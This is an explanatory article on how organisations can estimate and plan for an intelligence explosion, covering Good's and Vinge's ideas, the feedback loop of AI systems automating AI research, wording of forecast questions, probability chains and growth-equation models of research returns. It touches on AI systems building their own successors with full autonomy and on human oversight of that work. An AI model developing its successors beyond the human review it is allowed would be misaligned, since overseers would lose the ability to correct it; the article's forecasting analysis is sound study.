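# Planning for an intelligence explosion: how organisations can estimate its probability, and what to do when the estimate is unreliable

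## What an intelligence explosion is and why organisations plan for it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems that do AI research, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. None has happened. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers, science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists. It became a practical concern for planners in 2025 and 2026, when the companies that build the most capable AI systems began using those systems for a large part of the development work. An organisation whose plans run for several years now has to decide how much weight to give the possibility, and will eventually be asked to estimate its probability.

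### From Good's argument to the singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion before he named it. Good (1962) imagined engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard and then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then develop explosively.

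The standard form came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

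Good's argument supports the claim that a very capable machine could design a better one, but not that the better one would be *much* better or would come soon. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be slow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's claim as a question about returns, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by reinvesting the intelligence it has. The quantitative work of the 2020s is largely an attempt to measure that return.

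The word "singularity" has a separate history. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and novelist, quoted the remark but thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress. Vinge used the word for the arrival of superhuman intellect, the point at which "our models must be discarded", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could also come from computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology, so it could arrive without any AI system doing AI research.

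Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, put the terms in a causal order. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the supposed end state. The distinction matters when estimating probabilities because each can occur without the next. AI systems could improve their successors for years with returns too small to speed up progress much. AI research could also speed up greatly while laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation keep the rest of the economy near its old pace, in which case many existing models of the world would still work. A singularity is also a poor forecasting target because it is hard to say what observation would show that it had occurred.

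People also use "recursive self-improvement" in more than one sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. In the wider sense, AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve their successors further, and humans can remain involved as the process speeds up. Zhang and colleagues distinguish systems that get better at a task within a fixed method from systems that get better at *improving*. They place current systems in the first, weaker category and note that many self-improvement loops stall after a few rounds unless something outside the model checks the results.

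### The feedback loop and what slows it

Policymakers are now concerned with a narrower version of the idea than Good's. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better algorithms, data and code while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. They single out software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas new chips usually require years of construction and manufacturing. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have a commercial stake in the subject.

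The loop starts when an AI system takes over some research tasks and does them faster or more cheaply than a person, which in effect gives the company more researchers. The larger workforce finds improvements sooner. Some make the next system more capable, and others reduce the computing power it needs, so the same chips can run more copies. When the company puts the new system to work, the effective workforce grows again without the company hiring anyone or buying more chips.

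Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce by dividing the tokens OpenAI could generate in a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) by the tokens a model uses to do a day's research. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. That gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also counts researchers without measuring their combined output, and 20 million copies of a good researcher would duplicate much of each other's work.

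Feedback loops of this kind are common in technology. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. This loop might be unusual in how much of the work it includes. If AI systems did all of it, the present pace of efficiency gains alone would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years, according to the same paper. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

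Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) describes a small example of AI speeding up AI development. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had spent months cutting the time it took to train a small language model, and had reached just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the task to an AI agent, which cut the time to an hour and 39 minutes within about a week. The agent made ordinary changes that Karpathy had missed, such as choosing better starting values for the training run. The small model did not then replace the agent, so the agent's work did not improve the agent itself.

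Four frictions work against an intelligence explosion. The most studied is diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers, because people make the easy discoveries first. An AI workforce might grow fast enough to overcome this. Existing estimates lean towards acceleration, but they rely on limited data and some strong modelling assumptions.

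Limited compute and data are the next obstacle. Researchers need chips to run experiments. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs to remain informative, a fixed stock of chips would prevent a software intelligence explosion, however many researchers were available. It is unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but they may learn little from them about what works at the largest scale. Chips are also needed to serve paying customers. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, which works well for mathematics, programming and much of AI research, but much less well for biology.

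Tasks that resist automation also limit the speed-up. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, the whole would go only 20 times faster. At 80%, the limit is five times. A high level of automation can therefore produce a modest speed-up, and the last few tasks affect the overall speed far more than their share of the work suggests. These tasks are also hard to identify in advance. Designing new algorithms looked relatively safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it in May 2025, while an AI system may take longer to learn to negotiate for an archive of undigitised papers.

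Finally, some processes take a fixed time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and even a brilliant research team has to wait for the run to finish. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, or find ways to train it with less computation, but nobody knows how much these workarounds can help.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent pathway to a software intelligence explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. They add that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems were probably approaching it. A pathway can be consistent with the evidence without being likely, so citing the paper to show that an explosion is likely would overstate its conclusion.

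### How much of AI research AI systems already do

Most of the published figures come from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chan and colleagues cite two of them. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

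Neither figure measures speed. Along with the code share, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines and ignores their quality. The 26% comes from a scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that it refers to AL4, at which an AI system does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5. It drew the measurement from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the company's cautions that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work is risky.

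A direct estimate of the pace of progress is more modest. The research organisation METR found Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). At that rate, a company would have to absorb almost two years of progress in one, which is a large change but still well short of years of progress in months.

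People still mostly chose the problems. In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, which cost roughly $18,000. But humans had picked the question and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The largest disagreement behind people's different probability estimates is probably whether judgement about what to work on will remain a bottleneck or be the next skill to be automated.

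### Which organisations face the question

AI developers face it first. They decide how much computing power goes to safety research (about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in a sample week of July 2026), how closely people review AI systems' work on their own successors, and whether to slow down. Those decisions can be hard to reconcile with a developer's other decisions. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development while preparing to go public, so prospective shareholders had to value a company that was warning about its own business.

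Firms that buy AI services, or compete with them, have to decide how long their contracts should run, how long to plan for their products to last and whom to hire. Anthropic is an early example of a firm changing whom it hires. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires from early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026). A firm that copies this policy is betting that AI systems will be able to do senior work by the time today's juniors would have become senior. It will save money if that happens, but otherwise it will be short of senior people and have no quick way to train more.

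Investors in data centres need chips to earn money for years, and a sudden jump in software efficiency would make any forecast of demand unreliable. Insurers set premiums largely from past claims, which would be a poor guide if AI-assisted cyberattacks multiplied within one policy year. A charitable foundation has to decide whether to spend its endowment over two years or twenty, and the right choice depends heavily on when its money could still make a difference.

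Public bodies need a long time to prepare. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he expected AI progress to speed up, and the company wanted lawmakers to hear about the subject early. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of pacing it, and to prepare for the effects. They argue that this work has to begin before an intelligence explosion because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. However, acting early could delay medical advances, and a government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except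 one it favours.

### Probability, expected value and uncertainty

In each of these decisions, an organisation weighs what it gives up today against a gain or loss that comes only if an intelligence explosion happens. This requires a few concepts from probability and economics.

A *subjective probability* is a degree of belief stated as a number. Clark, for instance, puts a 60% chance on an AI system being able, by the end of 2028, to create its own successor with no human involvement. (That is not quite an intelligence explosion, since a system might build its successor slowly.) The 60% describes Clark's confidence, since there is no set of similar worlds in which to count how often the event happens. It can be defined in terms of a bet, in that someone with this confidence should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. Two people can look at the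 same evidence and hold different subjective probabilities without either making a logical mistake.

*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at 20% if about twenty of them happen. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. A forecaster can build a record on elections or AI benchmarks, but relying on that record for an event without precedent assumes that the skill carries over.

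*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes of a choice, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would save $30 million if an intelligence explosion occurred within five years. At a probability of 10%, its expected value is 0.10 × 30 − 2, a gain of $1 million. At 5%, it is 0.05 × 30 − 2, a loss of $0.5 million. By this measure the precaution is worth taking at 10% but not at 5%, though most people would call both probabilities "unlikely".

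The economist Frank Knight gave the classic reason for distrusting such calculations. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used *risk* for cases where people can measure the probability, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what fraction will, and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight used *uncertainty* for situations too unusual to group with others, where nobody can measure the probability in these ways. He recognised that people still form estimates under uncertainty, but they have no record of frequencies to check them against.

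An intelligence explosion counts as uncertainty by Knight's test. Subjectivists in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage would answer that the organisation has to act anyway. An insurer that refuses to name a probability must still write the policy or decline it, and either choice makes sense only over some range of probabilities. Both sides seem partly right. The insurer's choice does commit it to a range, but if one forecaster says 10% and another says 30%, little besides temperament may explain the difference.

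## Wording the forecast question

Two forecasters who put the probability of an intelligence explosion at 10% and 30% may not disagree, because they may be forecasting different events. A probability is meaningful only if the question specifies what has to happen, by what date, under what conditions, and who will judge whether it happened.

Small changes of wording can move a forecast by decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate all human occupations. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first.

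A forecast question that uses a standard term can still be ambiguous. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that most terms in this field are never reused after they are coined. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, but its meaning still varies. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes AI replacing human researchers from a system rebuilding itself while keeping its memories and goals. Someone could reasonably give the first a high probability and the second almost none.

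### The events people forecast

The best-known recent forecasts concern four different events. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives the 60% probability for an AI system that builds its own successor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the Superhuman AI Researcher, and an AI that can do all white-collar work. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) about a large acceleration of progress.

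| Event | Forecast | Deadline | Condition | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can build its successor without humans | About 60% (Clark) | End of 2028 | None stated | Nobody named |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" (Lifland and colleagues) | End of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Nobody named |
| AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% (Lifland and colleagues) | End of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Nobody named |
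| Six years of progress in two | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% (METR) | End of 2028 | None | A hypothetical expert panel |

Clark's description of the event changes within the essay, from a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" near the start to a frontier model that can train a successor version of itself near the end. Training a model with a known method is a smaller job than finding a better method. Clark thinks AI can already do much or all of the engineering but is unsure how much of the research it can do. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark described telling a system "Make a better version of yourself" and leaving it to work, which also requires the successor to be better. These differences could decide the answer to a forecast question. Hindustan Times reported in 2026 that no model could yet build its own successor but that big models could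 already build smaller ones on their own, so a loosely worded question might already count as settled.

The date matters too. Clark gives 30% for 2027 and 60% for the end of 2028. A firm whose plan ends in December 2027 would double Clark's estimate for that period if it used the better-known 2028 figure.

The AI Futures Project defines the Superhuman AI Researcher more strictly. The system must do all of an AI company's coding and match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best researcher. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The system can use no more than 5% of the company's computing power for the coding and 1% for the rest. The definition is clear, but probably no company will run the comparison, so somebody would have to judge the result from indirect evidence. The word "likely" is also vague. Zvi Mowshowitz,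 who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the probability of the same milestone in 2027 at slightly under 50%. The two forecasts for this event differ, but perhaps by only a few percentage points if "likely" means 55%.

"All white-collar work" is shorthand for whether a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system need not do all those jobs at once, and no employer has to adopt it. A personnel department would therefore be wrong to read 35–65% as the chance that most office jobs will disappear by 2028, because that also depends on what employers do with the system.

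Only METR's question is about the pace of progress, which defines an intelligence explosion. METR measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much of it for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would be three times the earlier pace.

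"Years of progress within months" could describe very different amounts of progress. The research organisation Forethought modelled how far a software intelligence explosion would go once AI systems could fully automate AI research. It estimated a probability of about 60% for at least three years of progress in a year or less, 40% for three years in four months, and 10% for ten years in four months. Chan and colleagues' definition, years of advances in "months or less", covers nearly all of these outcomes, so a planner who adopts it still has to specify how many years of progress and within how many months.

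Forecasters interpreted even METR's careful wording in different ways. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. Part of the gap between 20% and 8% may therefore come from different readings of the question. An organisation can detect such differences with little effort by asking forecasters to describe in a few sentences the world in which the answer is yes.

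### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Lifland and colleagues forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The title of their post gives 2027 as the date of an intelligence explosion but omits this condition. They had been unclear about the condition until earlier in 2026, when they noticed that their documentation implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had not allowed for them.

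With this condition, the forecast describes how fast the technology could advance if nobody slowed it down. Most planners, including insurers and pension funds, need the unconditional probability, which also accounts for a possible slowdown. Suppose the forecast is 60% without a slowdown, the planner thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance, and the milestone would still arrive on time in 10% of cases with a slowdown. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5%.

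A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown, by contrast, needs to know what happens if it does nothing, so the 60% is close to the right input. If it used 47.5%, it would be counting its own possible intervention as a reason to think intervention less necessary. The same applies, more weakly, to a large AI developer that could persuade others to slow down with it.

The condition also affects whether anyone can check the forecast later. If governments pause AI development in 2027, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post, which does not contradict their forecast, because the forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. If governments only delay a few releases, people can disagree about whether the slowdown was "substantial", so an organisation that quotes the forecast should write down beforehand what would count.

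### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute had a subtler problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 it gave panellists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days and weeks. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, say each scenario best matched what had happened.

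The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% *chance*, and a footnote described the question in a third way, as asking for the probability that panellists would choose that scenario. Readers objected in November 2025 because a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

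The size of the error depends on how panellists expected each other to answer. A forecaster might think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. The expected share is then 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 35%. This forecaster should therefore answer 35% under the institute's scoring rule, which penalised the square of the error. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster who answers 23% believes rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. Readers cannot tell from the published average which beliefs lay behind it.

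The institute worded the question this way because a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if someone decides whether progress was rapid, and it trusted the future panel's collective judgement more than any single expert's. A co-author also replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. By early December the institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It had also agreed to make clear that "rapid" meant the best match of three options, which does not require everything in the scenario to come true.

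Correcting the report could not fix the answers themselves. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it scenario description, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave shares and others probabilities, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. An organisation that still has "23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030" in a planning document should delete it.

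Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked directly for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, and a median year of 2050 *if* it happens. The summary heading shortens this to a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but together the two answers imply only about a 40% chance by that year (0.8 × 0.5).

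### Breaking the question into a chain

All of these forecasts are about the world, but a planner needs to know whether the event will matter to a particular organisation in time to affect its plans. One way to answer this is to split the question into three steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

The first step is that AI systems automate AI research by a stated date. The question needs an exact test for "automate", because the next estimate depends on which test is used. METR's experts gave different estimates for the threefold acceleration under two conditions that both sound like "AI research is automated". They gave it a 20.5% chance if AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, and thought it more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

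The feedback loop also has to sustain itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines this as AI progress that keeps accelerating even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. AI systems can help researchers a great deal without meeting that standard.

In the last step, the effects reach the organisation within its planning period. People may disagree about this step the most. METR asked superforecasters and experts about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event and the experts' was above 18%, and the gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration.

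Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation gives the three steps probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion happens and affects the organisation in time. A more sceptical colleague might say 30%, 20% and 30%, which gives 1.8%, while a less sceptical one might say 70%, 60% and 80%, which gives 33.6%. The two colleagues differ by at most a factor of three on any step, but their results differ by a factor of almost nineteen. Such extreme results require someone to lean the same way on every step, as a generally sceptical or generally excitable person does.

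The chain is useful because it shows where colleagues disagree. As a way of producing a number it has two traps.

When one step depends on another, the second estimate has to be for cases in which the first step has happened by the deadline, and those cases are unusual. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, 17% of simulations had a very strong loop, in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took at most about 70% as long as the one before. Among simulations that automated coding in 2027, the share was 35%. If automation in 2027 has a 20% chance, the probability of both steps is therefore 7%, not the 3.4% that the overall share would give. The 35% is not a measurement, because this link is partly an assumption of the model. Timing can also lower the second estimate, since automation that arrives in the last month before the deadline leaves little time for its effects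 to reach anyone.

*Omitted routes.* Multiplying the steps of a chain gives the probability of one path and leaves out all the others. The second step above counts only loops that would run without extra hardware, but companies will probably keep buying chips, and a loop that fades on a fixed stock might continue on a growing one. In the example, AI research is automated but the loop fails to sustain itself in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. If hardware growth still produced an explosion that reached the organisation in a fifth of those cases, the total would rise by 6 points, from 10% to 16%. Lifland made a similar correction to the 2025 model, mainly because it left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The correction raised the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%.

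Splitting the question into more steps makes the second trap worse. Ten steps that each look 80% likely have a combined probability of 11% when multiplied together.

### A model question

A question about a benchmark score would be the easiest to check, but it can miss what people disagree about. Epoch AI found that people who expected very capable AI by 2030 and people who expected it later had forecast 2025's AI progress about equally well. Some of them differ over what the scores mean, so a question about scores would not separate them. A question about a vaguely defined event is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outsider had to make Anthropic's prediction more precise before anyone could show it to be true or false.

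The question below is written for an insurer that sells cover against cyberattacks. Resolving it requires some judgement, and the wording names the judge in advance. METR is a plausible judge because it has already estimated how much faster Anthropic's progress has become and how much of the increase is due to AI. The question asks directly about the pace of progress, so explosions that rely on new hardware count. The final part asks about insurance claims with and without an explosion, because cyberattacks could multiply either way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a similar method, in which forecasters considered specific scenarios of AI progress so that the institute could partly isolate the risk that rapid progress adds.

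> What is the probability that, in some six-month period between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, the effective compute of the best AI systems at any one company grows by at least as large a factor as that of the world's best AI systems grew between 1 January 2021 and 1 January 2024, with AI systems' own research causing more than half of the speed-up? "Effective compute" has the meaning METR gave it in August 2025. Unreleased systems count. The forecast should include the chance that governments or companies slow AI development. If they do and the growth does not occur, the answer is No. METR's published estimates settle the question. If METR has published no estimates covering the period by 30 June 2030, three judges decide on the public evidence by 30 September 2030. The answer is then Yes if at least two judges think it more likely than not that the growth occurred, and No otherwise.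 The insurer names the judges before anyone makes a forecast, and none of them may work for an AI developer or hold shares in one. If the answer is Yes, what is the probability that the insurer's cyberattack claims exceed three times their yearly average for 2024 to 2026 in at least one calendar year from 2027 to 2030? What is that probability if the answer is No? The insurer's audited accounts settle whether claims exceeded that level.

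## Estimating the probability from models of AI research

Economists have models of how research effort turns into technical progress, and several groups have adapted them to research done by AI systems. Each model gives a condition under which progress keeps accelerating. Forecasters can check that condition against data on past AI progress, which makes their reasoning easier to inspect than a bare intuition. They still have to guess a lot, because nobody has good measurements of the most important quantities.

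### The growth equation

Much of this work starts from one equation, which Chan and colleagues set out in a supplement to their paper:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, for example the useful work an AI system does per unit of computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. Doubling their number doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

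Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or proportional improvement per month:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Because A is in the denominator, better software makes the next 1% improvement harder to find. A company with human researchers can compensate by hiring more of them. To keep the growth rate steady, E^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so software quality doubles r = λ/β times for each doubling of research labour, where r is the returns to research effort.

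Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. The step E = kA is straightforward when improvements make AI systems cheaper to run. When improvements make the systems more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they admit is questionable.

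Their worked example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives r = 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long AI training efficiency takes to double. The table compares this case with two lower values of r, keeping β at 1.01. Times are in months.

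| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| All nine together | 17.3 | 40.5 | 54.5 |

At r = 1.39, nine doublings (a 512-fold improvement) take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The infinitely many doublings after that take less than two more months in total, so software quality becomes infinite in month 19. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts that point at 16.65 months because it treats 4.5 months as the doubling time at the first instant, before any acceleration. "About 17 months" can therefore mean either the time to a tenfold speed-up or the time to infinity, depending on the paper.

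At r = 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. Progress slows only gradually and would still look very fast by the standards of most industries. After one year the two cases are not far apart, with about 3.7 doublings at r = 1.39 and 2.5 at r = 0.9.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates but not how soon. A λ of 1.40 is high, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, and most versions of the theory cap λ at 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, r is still 1.39, but the model reaches infinity in month 26 instead of month 19.

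### Where the equation breaks down

Nobody working on these models seems to expect software quality to become infinite. In the worked example, the twentieth doubling would take about 19 hours. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Economists have also mainly tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table.

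In the example, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, but training a leading model takes three months or more. From the third doubling to the twentieth, the forecast therefore depends on finding improvements that do not need a full new training run.

Such a curve can mislead if it is taken too literally. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population over one to two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed, so the curve stopped being useful decades before that date.

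Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the acceleration is likely to stop because of a limit on the *generation time*, the time from one AI system to its improved successor. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, however short, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so capability cannot become infinite, even if the improvements are very large. Ord thinks progress might speed up while machines replace people in developing each successor, settle at a fast but steady growth rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and eventually level off.

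An intelligence explosion requires only that years of progress happen within months, not that growth become infinite. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year. An explosion in this sense can happen even when r is below 1. If r is 0.9 and automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 20, the growth rate jumps about fifteenfold and then begins to fade, but the nine doublings that would have taken 40 months at the old pace take less than four.

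Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration (r > 1) as necessary for a software intelligence explosion. This requirement looks too strict if automation arrives abruptly. It is also insufficient, since an r barely above 1 could take many years to produce a noticeable speed-up. The probability that r exceeds 1 is therefore not the probability of an intelligence explosion, although people often use it that way.

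### Measuring the returns to research effort

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period when progress was steady. Researchers usually measure efficiency by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Research effort is harder to measure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), used the number of different people publishing papers in a field.

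The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant of the three areas, but the lower bound of their interval is so close to 1 that correcting a modest upward bias could move it below 1.

Other estimates vary similarly widely. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gave a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated a central value of 1.2 from computer vision data, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues gave a lower estimate of 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Most of the central values are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration, but four of the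 six ranges extend below 1.

The estimates could be too high because computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some software improvements work well only in very large models, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower than the historical estimates in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips is fixed.

They could also be too low. Most of them leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training, and better tools for the model to use. Counting authors can distort the result in either direction. If a neighbouring field contributes ideas and is growing at a different rate, leaving out its researchers gives the wrong growth rate for research effort.

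Even a perfect measurement of r would apply only to the period it came from. Ord shows that whether growth heads towards infinity depends on returns at every future level of capability, so a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, so readers should check the definition before comparing figures.)

### Tadepalli's two conditions

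*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, replaces the single condition on r with two, because in the basic equation enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Taken literally, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

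Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI systems can do. *Efficiency* is how much work they do per unit of computing power on the tasks they can do. The tasks are complements, meaning slow progress on one limits the value of fast progress on the others.

A software intelligence explosion needs the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1, because the slower of the two sets the long-run pace. Efficiency gains alone let AI systems finish their own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people have to do still hold up the research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

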